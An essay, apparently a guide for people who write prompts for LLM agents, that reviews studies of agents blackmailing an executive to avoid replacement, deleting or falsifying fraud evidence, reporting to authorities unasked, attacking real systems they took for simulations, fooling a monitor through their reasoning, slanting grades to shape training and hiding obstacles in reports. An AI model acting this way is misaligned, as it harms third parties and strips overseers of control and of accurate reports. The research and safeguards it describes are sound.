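The reasoning setting has a stronger effect than either kind of prompt. Cherep and colleagues varied it within three models, which is a fairer test than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, since those two differ in much more than how long they reason. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 took the default basket 99% of the time. At medium, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took the default less often than people did. GPT-5 accepted 64% of early suggestions at minimal and 60% at low, both significantly above the human rate of 35%, but at medium it no longer differed significantly from people.

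The pattern was less consistent for highlights. GPT-5 started with the less valuable highlighted row less often as its reasoning increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often at medium reasoning than at low.

In rounds with a default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at the low reasoning setting as at minimal, and about 100 times as much at medium. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports this as the cost relative to "standard models", but the paper compares GPT-5 only with itself at the minimal setting, where it reasons very little. The ratio would be smaller for an operator who already uses a low or medium setting.

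The absolute cost matters more for a single purchase. At the low setting, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, and a round with a default took 1 to 12 steps, so a round used at most about 6,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost 6 cents, which is trivial for a $120 pair of headphones. An operator whose agents make 1,000 such decisions a day would pay about $1,800 a month.

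Whether that money is well spent depends on the cue. With a default present, models earned nearly the same points whether they accepted it automatically or thought about it first. With random suggestions, the models that matched people's earnings were all strong reasoning models, so extra reasoning is probably more useful there. A cue can also raise the cost by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much in rounds with a default as in rounds without one, possibly because it reasoned more about the offer.

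### Reasoning in a grocery store

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested newer models in a browser. In the simulated grocery store, 3,600 agents shopped for a dinner with friends. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. Some agents found one product already selected, others saw a label saying that one had the highest customer satisfaction rate in its category, and a control group saw neither. Half of the agents in each group had reasoning turned off and half had it set to high.

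The researchers based their predictions on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slower, deliberate kind. They expected high reasoning to weaken the effect of the default, which works without much thought, and to strengthen the effect of the satisfaction label, which works only if the agent considers it. Both predictions held on average. With high reasoning, agents accepted the default 86% of the time, down from 92%, and chose the labeled product 98% of the time, up from 96%.

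The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the estimated rates with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The rates for the Gemini models' response to the label were calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Kept the default | Followed the satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
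| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → almost 100% |

The first three are the larger flagship models, and the last three are their smaller counterparts. Because of the counterbalancing, an agent that ignored defaults would keep them 50% of the time. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept them at almost exactly that rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two thirds of the total drop across the six models, and GPT-5.4-mini accounts for more than half of the total rise in response to the label.

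The researchers conclude that reasoning weakened defaults mainly in flagship models and strengthened the label's effect mainly in small ones. With or without reasoning, defaults influenced the small models more, and the label influenced the flagships more. The researchers had not planned to compare small and flagship models, and they call the comparison tentative. Their caution is justified with only three models of each size, particularly since reasoning hardly changed how Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to defaults. The flagships also followed the label so consistently with reasoning off that turning it on could hardly have increased the label's effect.

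Comparing the models is also difficult because "reasoning off" did not mean the same thing for each company. The researchers checked the setting by asking the models to count letters in real words and made-up ones such as "waspbewwy". High reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%. On "waspbewwy", GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to 100 out of 100. But the Claude models were always right even with reasoning off, because they usually spelled the word out in their visible answers, which the OpenAI models almost never did. So the reasoning setting may have had no clear effect on Claude's response to defaults because the Claude agents were reasoning in both conditions.

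This may also help explain why asking a model to think step by step often changes little. A model that already writes out its steps doesn't need to be asked. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money should check the visible output, since the model may reason there instead.

### Is following a satisfaction rating an error?

It was sensible for the agents to use the satisfaction rate as a tie-breaker between two kinds of milk, because they had little else to go on. Their prompt asked them to learn about the products and select the ones they preferred, without mentioning price, diet or taste, and each product had only a picture and a short description. The researchers describe the increase from 96% to 98% as greater susceptibility, but it is hard to see it as a fault in the agents' judgment.

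A preselected product is different because the page gave no reason for the selection. The shop may have been recommending the product, or the product may just as well have had the highest profit margin. If reasoning reduces the effect of an unexplained selection and slightly increases the effect of customer satisfaction, the agents could be giving more weight to relevant information. That would explain both results, and neither would show that reasoning made the agents worse.

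Alternatively, reasoning may make agents better at justifying whatever the page promotes. This seemed to happen in the *DECEPTICON* run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash bought the air fryer from a pop-up it had closed. The grocery experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the label never conflicted with anything the user wanted. A better test would put the label on the more expensive of two otherwise identical products and have the user ask for the cheapest option. An agent that reasoned well would then ignore the label more often at the high setting.

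### Reconciling the two studies

In both studies, agents accepted defaults less often when they reasoned more, even though one study used a text game and the other a browser, and they tested different generations of models. The results on recommendations seem to conflict, since more reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to follow a suggested basket but made GPT-5.4-mini more likely to follow a satisfaction label.

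The difference may depend on whether the agent could check what it was told. In the basket game, it could reveal a few more cells and calculate whether the suggested basket was likely to win. In the grocery store, it could not verify the satisfaction rate or compare it with a price. More thinking helps an agent use the information it can get, but doesn't help it find out whether a shop's claim is true. This explanation fits most of the results, though not Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the highlights, and neither study tested it directly. A direct test would give agents the same recommendation with and without a way to check it, at two reasoning settings.

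An operator therefore has reason to choose the reasoning setting to suit the decision. Higher reasoning is most likely to be worth paying for when the prompt contains a rule the agent has to calculate, such as the $5 rate for Sarah's headphones, and the page contains the facts it needs. The operator could test the $4, $8, $12 and $16 price differences at a low and a high setting, with a "best seller" badge on the wrong pair in half the runs. If the agent buys the right pair just as often at the low setting, the extra reasoning isn't worth paying for on that task. If it follows the badge at both settings, the operator could add a sentence telling it to calculate the trade-off before considering any badge, and rerun the same choices.

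## How to write goals, limits and premises for agents that can do harm

An agent that can send email, delete files or run commands can do serious harm, and its prompt affects how often it does. In experiments, agents took more harmful actions when they were told they could use any strategy. Explicit prohibitions reduced these actions but did not eliminate them. False claims about an agent's situation were hard to correct later because agents tended to explain away contrary evidence.

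### How hard to push a goal

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which an agent pursues its own aims against its operator's wishes, placed an agent in a simulated company. The agent read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a 2026 retest, reports that the leading models in the 2025 study blackmailed the executive in 80% to 96% of runs. The retest ran the same scenario with seven smaller models, 100 times per condition, and varied the system prompt. The table shows blackmail rates for three of these models under the original prompt and two altered versions.

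| System prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| With a safety instruction | 15% | 8% | 1% |
| With permission to use any strategy | 61% | 68% | Not reported |

The permissive version told the agent to use all available information to achieve its goals, including personal information about the people involved, and ended with "Do not hold back." Developers often write milder lines of this kind, such as "use all tools available". The experiment added all the permissive lines together, so it can't show whether the encouragement or the explicit permission to use personal information had the larger effect.

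None of the three models in the table blackmailed anyone when the agent's goal conflicted with the company's new direction but nobody planned to replace the agent. When there was a plan to replace the agent but no conflict, the blackmail rate was at most 1%. An operator who tests a strongly worded goal only under ordinary conditions could therefore miss its worst effect, which may appear only in circumstances the operator did not write into the prompt.

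The results also depended on the model. Permission to use any strategy raised Phi-4's rate only from 0% to 1%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rate stayed at 0%.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a more ordinary-sounding goal. An agent monitored messages at a fictional bank under instructions to put profitability first and obey the chief executive, who then asked it to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee. Across 16 models, agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Twelve models did so in at least half of their runs. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

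Every run used the same prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profit goal from that of the executive's order. But it shows that an instruction to obey a senior person needs an exception for illegal or dangerous requests. Before adding a line such as "do whatever it takes", an operator should check that it improves the agent's normal work, since it could make rare situations more dangerous.

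### How much a prohibition helps

The blackmail tests used a general safety instruction, along the lines of "do not jeopardize human safety". In Anthropic's original study, it lowered one blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In the retest, it cut the smaller models' rates roughly in half, and the researchers concluded that it worked about equally well regardless of model size.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 100 runs per condition, Ministral's drop from 18% to 8% is compatible with a true relative reduction of about 3% to 80%. The comparison also depends on the measure. The drop from 96% to 37% cuts the odds by a factor of 41, while Gemma's drop from 28% to 15% cuts them by a factor of only 2.2.

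A rule that names the forbidden act might work better than a general one. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* recommends "Do not use personal information as leverage", but it tested a general instruction instead. When Vijjini and colleagues defined harmful compliance in the prompt, GPT-5 almost stopped complying with harmful requests, though Llama 3.1 8B improved much less.

If an agent still takes a prohibited action in 1% of the situations that encourage it, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent situations of this kind is 63%. For actions that the operator can't undo, such as deleting records, a prohibition in the prompt should therefore supplement a technical limit, such as withholding permission to delete.

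### Personas that invite initiative

A persona describes the character an agent should play. An operator might describe a principled, independent employee, hoping for better judgment, but an agent given this persona may also start acting on its own.

SnitchBench, a test by the developer Theo Browne, shows one way this can happen. The agent keeps logs for a fictional drug company and reads documents showing that the company is hiding deaths in a clinical trial. One version of the prompt adds that the agent should "act boldly in service of your values" and follow its conscience even against routine procedure. Browne ran each combination of prompt and tool 20 times. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* gives these rates for Grok 4:

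| Tool and prompt | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
| Email, without the bold persona | 100% | 80% |
| Email, with the bold persona | 100% | 90% |
| Command line, without the bold persona | 85% | 45% |
| Command line, with the bold persona | 100% | 100% |

The persona clearly made agents contact the media more often through the command line. With only 20 runs per condition, the other increases are too small to distinguish from chance. The available tool also affected the result, possibly because having an email tool prompts agents to write to someone.

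Differences between models were at least as large as the effect of the persona. With the bold persona and an email tool, models contacted the government in anywhere from just over 25% of runs (o4-mini) to 100% (several other models) (Willison, 2025, *How often do LLMs snitch?*). Under the same persona, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contacted the government in 80% of runs with email but never with the command line. These figures all come from tests involving one fictional company, so they don't give a general ranking of models, tools and personas, but they are a good reason to test a persona on the model and tools the operator will use.

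Whether an agent is wrong to report suspected wrongdoing depends partly on whether its suspicion is correct. A human employee who found evidence of hidden deaths might have a duty to report it, but an agent may have incomplete or misleading information. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, as Willison quotes it, advised caution with instructions that invite "high-agency behavior" in situations that could look ethically questionable.

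Agents can also err in the opposite direction. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a company and hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created records to hide evidence against him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. In a different run, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

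Lynch and colleagues argue that the agents should have responded to both temptations by refusing further help, which OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude also call for. An operator can make this explicit: "If you find signs of wrongdoing, stop, change no records and tell the compliance officer. Do not contact anyone outside the company." The person the agent is told to contact must not be the one under suspicion. Nobody has tested this exact wording. In a separate simulation, some agents overrode their supervisors' decisions, usually openly.

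### When a premise conflicts with the evidence

A premise is a claim about the agent's situation, such as "this is a test environment" or "you have no internet access". Operators often include one to save the agent time. If the premise is wrong, the agent has to decide whether to trust the prompt or what it sees.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models took harmful actions against real organizations during security exercises. The outside company that built the exercises stated in the prompts that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also did not list the systems that were part of the exercise.

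A simple calculation shows how evidence should affect a strong premise. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated. It then sees *k* independent signs that are each three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation become

odds = 99 / 3ᵏ

After five signs, the probability of a simulation has fallen from 99% to about 29%. But an agent can avoid this conclusion by assuming the simulation is more realistic. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same signs as the real one, so none of them would change the odds. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way when it described what it saw as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

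Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize the evidence by showing the tool results from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly treated about 1% of them that way during the run. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But the original model was not simply overlooking the evidence, since in 72% of cases it did address the question and described the result as part of a simulation.

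However, the model's stated belief may not have been the main cause of its actions. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger signs that the situation was real, the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At other points, the model had also noted in its reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

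Anthropic tested several other additions by replaying parts of the runs:

| Text added | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | The original harmful plan stopped, but in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| A reminder to use only the systems named in the task, just before the next action | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 90% of replays |
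| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 40% |
| A domain registration record showing that the target was a years-old business | Opus 4.7 | Interaction with the target changed from 69% to 67% |
| A notice on the target that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Interaction fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | Opus 4.7 | Interaction fell to 0% |

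Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real but assumed that the organizers had arranged access, so information about permission helped and proof that the company existed did not. An operator should therefore state what the agent may access, rather than rely on it to infer this from whether a system is real.

The effect of the scope reminder faded quickly. When the reminder came right before the action, 90% of replays stopped, compared with 55% when one turn separated them. These replays began in the middle of long runs, after the model had committed to a plan, so a limit at the start of a fresh task might last longer. Still, the result is a reason to repeat an important limit just before a risky action. The program that runs the agent can do this automatically whenever the agent tries to pay, publish or delete.

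Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the exercises without the false claim about internet access, so its experiments can't show how much harm that claim caused. A different security test suggests that such harm can occur without the claim. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

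In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so their harmful actions are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models' improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

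A false premise can also mislead the system that monitors the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Operators who use a second model to check an agent should have it judge the actions at least once without the agent's explanation.

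The safest premise is one that the operator has verified. If the operator isn't sure whether a premise is true, the prompt should set limits that apply either way, such as "These limits apply even if this looks like a test." Such limits would also be useful for a shopping agent. In training on a mock website, Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card without clear authorization, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

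### Telling an agent how its work will be used

A true premise can also distort an agent's work. Lynch and colleagues had models grade 18 transcripts in which another AI agent had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The graders had to label whether the agent had complied, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

One version of the prompt stated that transcripts with that label would be used to discourage similar behavior in future models. Under this version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence and 16.7% when it attached the same consequence to the opposite label. Moving the consequence to the opposite label lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time under the first version.

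The large changes within each Claude model are good evidence that the stated consequence affected the labels. They are weaker evidence of how Claude compares with other models, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models were especially likely to support.

Under the first version, a stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies then contained no usable label, mostly because it refused to give one. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the error rate was 4.4%. An operator can therefore get more honest grades by not telling the grader how the grades will be used and by giving it a way to decline.

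Expert review does not fully protect against this kind of slant. In an Anthropic study of agents' judgment calls, experts followed a hidden slant 86% of the time.

### Letting the agent stop

Some of the harm in the security exercises came after the assigned task had become impossible. In one run, the target had shut down automatically, and the agent went looking for it elsewhere. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that the agent could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In every replay that started before the agent began debating whether the internet was real, it quit within four turns of finding the target gone. In replays that started during that debate, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

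The software also has to let the agent stop, or permission to do so is of little use. In another run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried seven more times and eventually attacked systems unrelated to the exercise.

An agent that stops, or finishes only part of a job, also has to report what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An operator can add a similar line: "If something prevents you from finishing, say what it was and which parts are incomplete."

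### When the operator and the user want different things

In the examples so far, harmful instructions have mostly come from careless or dishonest people, but an operator can also have an ordinary commercial interest that conflicts with the user's. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, Princeton and the University of Washington, 2026) studied this conflict with 23 models. In one test, the model acted as a travel assistant, and its system prompt gave it an incentive to promote sponsored flights. These flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, about twice as much as the alternative.

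Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026) puts the rate at 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a different test, GPT-5.1 disrupted the user's purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. Some models also did not mention that the flight was sponsored, or steered users who sounded wealthier toward more expensive options, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*.

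An agent can legitimately mention a sponsored flight when its operator asks it to, but it harms users if it presents a flight at twice the price as the best choice or conceals the sponsorship. An operator who wants to earn commissions without misleading users could write, "You may show sponsored flights, but label them, show the cheapest suitable flight first and never hide a price."

Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tried four additions to the user's request. The most effective was an instruction of about thirty tokens asking for a table. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it shows the user both prices and leaves less room for persuasion. It would help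 less if the operator had also told the agent to omit the cheaper flights.

### Do contrived prompts produce the behavior they measure?

In many of these experiments, researchers give an agent odd instructions, incriminating documents and a convenient tool, then count how often it uses the tool. Willison calls SnitchBench "a fun exercise in play-acting" and attributes the result to the few lines of instructions about acting boldly. Critics made a similar point about Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes a commenter who mocks researchers for being surprised that an agent is ruthless after they told it to care only about its goal.

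*What can be learned from scary demos?* supports part of this objection. Its author removed the lines about unmonitored outputs from the milder SnitchBench prompt, then made the setup less strange by merging the agent's two tools and deleting the sentence that let it decide when to use them. With both changes, the models stopped reporting. When asked, they also recognized all the prompts as tests. The author concludes that the reporting depended on very unlikely coincidences, so its rate in the original test is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

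But a strong hint was not enough to produce every kind of bad behavior. In another version, the documents described a security flaw that would let the agent start producing large numbers of paperclips, and warned against using the link. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 almost never used it, and in the rare cases when they did, they said they were investigating the problem. Phi-4 almost always refused to blackmail, even with permission, which is further evidence that the prompt alone does not determine the result.

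The objection also matters less to people writing prompts than to people estimating how dangerous a model is. If one line makes an agent email a regulator, the operator has learned not to write that line. thezvi points out that people will routinely give models badly considered goals. The incidents that Anthropic investigated also weaken the objection, because nobody had designed those exercises to test whether the models would attack outsiders. But the tasks were unusual, and Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

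The percentages from scenarios chosen to produce failures are therefore poor forecasts of how often agents will fail in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the scenarios in which it fails. Comparing two wordings of the same prompt is more useful, because the scenario is equally contrived in both.

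### Testing limits on a shopping agent

For an agent that can pay for Sarah's headphones, the operator could write: "Use only this shop and the card labeled Sarah. Never use another card or account, even if this looks like a test site. If you can't complete the purchase, stop and tell me why. An unfinished purchase is fine."

To test these limits, the operator can build a copy of the shop in which Sarah's card fails and someone else's card is available. Half of the runs should use the full prompt, and half should omit the sentence about other cards. Within each half, the shop should look like a test site in some runs and a real shop in others. The operator can then see whether the prohibition works and whether signs of a test weaken it.

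Ruling out a rare violation takes many runs. If an agent never uses the wrong card in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% by the exact calculation, and after 300 it could be about 1%. If even 1% is too much, the program that handles payments should refuse every card but Sarah's.

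## How to check that a result survives rewording

A paraphrase test repeats an experiment with prompts reworded to keep the same meaning. "Never pay with another card" and "Do not use any other card to pay" give an agent the same rule, but testing one doesn't show how the agent would respond to the other. Many of the results so far come from a single wording. Allouah and colleagues, for instance, tried only one version of their instruction to ignore position. In the studies that have run paraphrase tests, large effects usually kept their direction, but the rate of a behavior sometimes changed by tens of percentage points.

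### Writing paraphrases that keep the meaning

The experimenter should write the paraphrases before seeing any results, and should change the words without changing what counts as a good outcome. "Purchase headphones for Sarah" is a paraphrase of "Buy headphones for Sarah", but "Find headphones for Sarah" isn't, because an agent could satisfy it by returning a list of options. "Buy Sarah some good headphones" adds a standard of quality that could lead the agent to give ratings more weight. To catch changes in meaning, the experimenter can ask two people who haven't seen the results to write down what each version requires and permits, then drop any version that differs from the original.

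A language model can write paraphrases quickly, but they need the same check. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten versions of each instruction by hand because they doubted that a model's versions would stay neutral.

The prompts from *Knowing But Not Doing*, the study of stated and enacted values, suggest that rewording a prompt can change its meaning. Huang and colleagues asked five models to make each prompt clear and suitable for language models, but did not ask them to keep its meaning. One version of the values questionnaire asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", and another asked about its actual behavior and decision-making patterns. The answer scales also differed. "Somewhat" was the label for 4 in the first version and 3 in the second, so a model with the same opinion both times could give two different scores.

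### Separating the wording from chance

An agent's choices vary even when the prompt stays the same, so each wording needs repeated runs. The next table uses invented numbers for an agent that shops for four products under three wordings. Each cell gives the effect of a "best seller" badge in percentage points, based on 100 runs with the badge and 100 without it.

| Wording | Headphones | Kettle | Lamp | Backpack | Average |
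|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy … for Sarah." | +30 | +24 | +6 | −4 | +14 |
| "Please purchase … for Sarah." | +26 | +20 | −6 | +8 | +12 |
| "Order … for Sarah." | +34 | +28 | +8 | −6 | +16 |

The **range** is the largest result minus the smallest. For the averages it is 16 − 12 = 4 points.

The **coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The three averages have a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 14, so their coefficient of variation is 2/14, or about 14%.

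**Sign agreement** is the share of items for which an effect has the same direction under two wordings. With *N* items and an effect Δ for each,

sign agreement = (number of items where Δ has the same sign under both wordings) / *N*

The agent's choices under "Buy" and "Please purchase" match for the headphones and the kettle but not for the lamp or the backpack, so the agreement rate is 50%. Its choices under "Buy" and "Order" match for all four items, so the rate is 100%.

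Each measure can mislead. The range tends to grow as the experimenter adds wordings, even if the wording has no effect. The coefficient of variation becomes huge when the mean is near zero. For example, it is 200% when the standard deviation is 2 points and the average effect is 1 point. In sign agreement, a change from +1 to −1 counts the same as a change from +30 to −30.

None of the three distinguishes the effect of the wording from chance. With 100 runs in each condition and shares near 50%, the standard error of one effect is about 7 points, and the standard error of an average over four products is about 3.5. Chance alone would therefore produce a range of about 6 points among three wordings, on average, and about 11 among ten. To estimate how much the wording contributes, the experimenter can subtract the variance expected from chance:

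variance due to wording ≈ variance of the averages − (standard error of one average)²

For the table, the estimate is 4 − 12.5 = −8.5, so these runs give no evidence that the wording mattered. The flipped signs for the lamp and the backpack could easily be chance too. If the averages had been 4, 14 and 24, the estimate would have been 100 − 12.5 = 87.5, or a standard deviation of about 9 points. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three wordings.

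The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed number of runs. Suppose the experimenter wants an agent's choice share for a request in general, not for one sentence. If shares vary across wordings with a standard deviation of σ, then with *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error is

√(σ²/*k* + 0.25/(*k* × *n*))

If the standard deviation between wordings (σ) is 10 points, splitting 1,000 runs evenly across ten wordings instead of using just one reduces the error from about 10 points to 3.5. Such tests can be cheap. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about five cents per run, so 1,000 runs like theirs would cost around $50, though stronger models and longer tasks cost more.

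### Cases where the wording mattered

Kozachek and Srivastava left agents in folders of public-service records with little or no instruction. They also tested rewordings of their prompts on two models, first in 80 runs in an empty workspace and then in 320 runs across the four folders, with ten runs for each combination of model, folder and wording.

The largest swing came from Qwen2.5 7B in the folder of college courses. Under the prompt "Do what you want.", in 60% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. The researchers reworded the prompt as "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do." One rewording lowered the rate to 0% and the other raised it to 100%. Two sets of ten runs would split that completely by chance less than once in 90,000 tries, so the wording almost certainly mattered, even allowing for the many comparisons in the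 study. Qwen also produced nothing in any of the ten runs under the first rewording, but something in five of ten under the second.

Llama 3.1 8B seemed just as sensitive to rewording in the folder on the city budget, but something else may have caused some or all of the difference. It produced something in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% and 100% under the same two rewordings. When the researchers later reran the original prompt, unchanged and with the same random seeds, the rate was 100%. Luck alone seldom produces a gap that large with 15 runs per batch, so the way the provider served the model may have changed in between. Running the wordings in random order, with the original among them, guards against mistaking such a change for an effect of the wording.

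The rewordings also changed how often agents tested their limits (for instance, by trying to use blocked software), which matters for safety. In the empty workspace, one model tested its limits in about three turns per run under the original prompts and almost never under the rewordings. In the city-budget folder, Llama did so more often when the researchers reworded "Do what you want." The study's finding that realistic records reduce this behavior by 60% therefore depends on the exact prompts, as the researchers acknowledge.

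In every folder and under every rewording, any file Llama wrote was generic filler, while Qwen never wrote filler. The type of output each model produced was more stable than how often it produced any.

Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) measured sign agreement in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*. Epidemiologists simulate how infections spread, and some now use language models to generate the simulated people's behavior. The researchers gave three models 224 profiles of people who inject drugs, describing each person once as stably housed and once as homeless, and asked for details such as how often the person injected in public. They then repeated the test with one paraphrase of the prompt. The table shows how often the effect of homelessness on a profile had the same sign under both prompts.

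| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting in public | 100% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Number of injections | 97.3% | 99.6% | 33.5% |
| Using other people's syringes | 69.6% | 94.6% | 40.2% |
| Overdoses | 49.1% | 100% | 32.1% |
| All nine outcomes | 82.8% | 93.3% | 57.3% |

The two extremes in the overdose row are less comparable than they look. DeepSeek scored 100% because it reported zero overdoses for every profile, housed or homeless, and the formula counts two zero effects as agreement. Claude's 100% for injecting in public is far more informative, because homelessness raised that outcome by an average of 56 points.

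Large effects generally survived better than small ones. For GPT-OSS, homelessness raised public injecting by 34 points, and the sign held for nearly every profile. Homelessness also lowered the use of other people's syringes by about one point, but the sign held for only 40% of profiles. DeepSeek is an exception, since the effect of homelessness on public injecting averaged 37 points but kept its sign for only three quarters of the profiles.

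Mao and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit random variation, but they did not rerun the original prompt to measure how much remained. They also tested only one paraphrase, so they couldn't tell whether it was unusual. The low figures show that the profile-level effects were fragile, but not how much of that fragility came from the wording.

### Cases where the result held

Huang and colleagues averaged their results over the five versions of each prompt and reported the coefficient of variation. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire about the models' own values, but 2.5% when models chose what advice to follow, 1.8% when they picked the action that best fit a named value, and 1.7% when they answered as someone who held that value.

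The gap is probably real but hard to interpret. The questionnaire's versions differed in meaning as well as wording, which would raise its figure. The coefficient also depends on how a scale is numbered. If a model's average answer on the 1-to-6 scale were 4, a coefficient of 9.3% would mean a spread of 0.37 points. Renumbering the same answers from 0 to 5 would lower the average to 3 and raise the coefficient to 12.4%.

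The low figures for decisions describe totals over thousands of questions, so opposite changes in individual answers could cancel out, as they can when an operator adds irrelevant text. This happened in the epidemiology simulation. Under the paraphrased prompt, homelessness changed 19 of GPT-OSS's profiles from uninfected with hepatitis C to infected and another 19 the other way, so the average effect was zero.

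Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested a cue, the share of a person's friends who had already adopted something. Agents and people chose among messaging apps or energy policies, and the researchers estimated each one's adoption threshold, the share of friends who must adopt before that agent or person does. If *U₀* is the utility of changing nothing, *Uₐ* the utility of the option's own features and γ the extra utility if every friend has adopted it, the threshold is

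τ = (*U₀* − *Uₐ*) / γ

With *U₀* at 2, *Uₐ* at 1.4 and γ at 1.5, the threshold is 0.4, so the agent adopts once 40% of its friends have. In both experiments, agents on all five models had lower average thresholds than people.

That finding held under four other versions of the prompt, but only one of them was a rewording, which cut the background text by more than 40%. The others changed which options the agent saw, their order, or whether it could see its earlier choices. The shorter version was a loose paraphrase. For example, the full text praised mobile-only apps for a "seamless, on-the-go communication experience", while the short one called them smartphone or tablet apps. A result that holds under that much change should also hold when a few words are replaced with synonyms.

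The evidence covers only GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because by the time Feng and colleagues ran these checks, two of the three other models were no longer available and the third had changed. This is a good reason to run a paraphrase test alongside the main experiment. The claim was also easy to preserve because it was only about direction, and the estimated thresholds did move slightly from version to version.

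### The same wordings, different models

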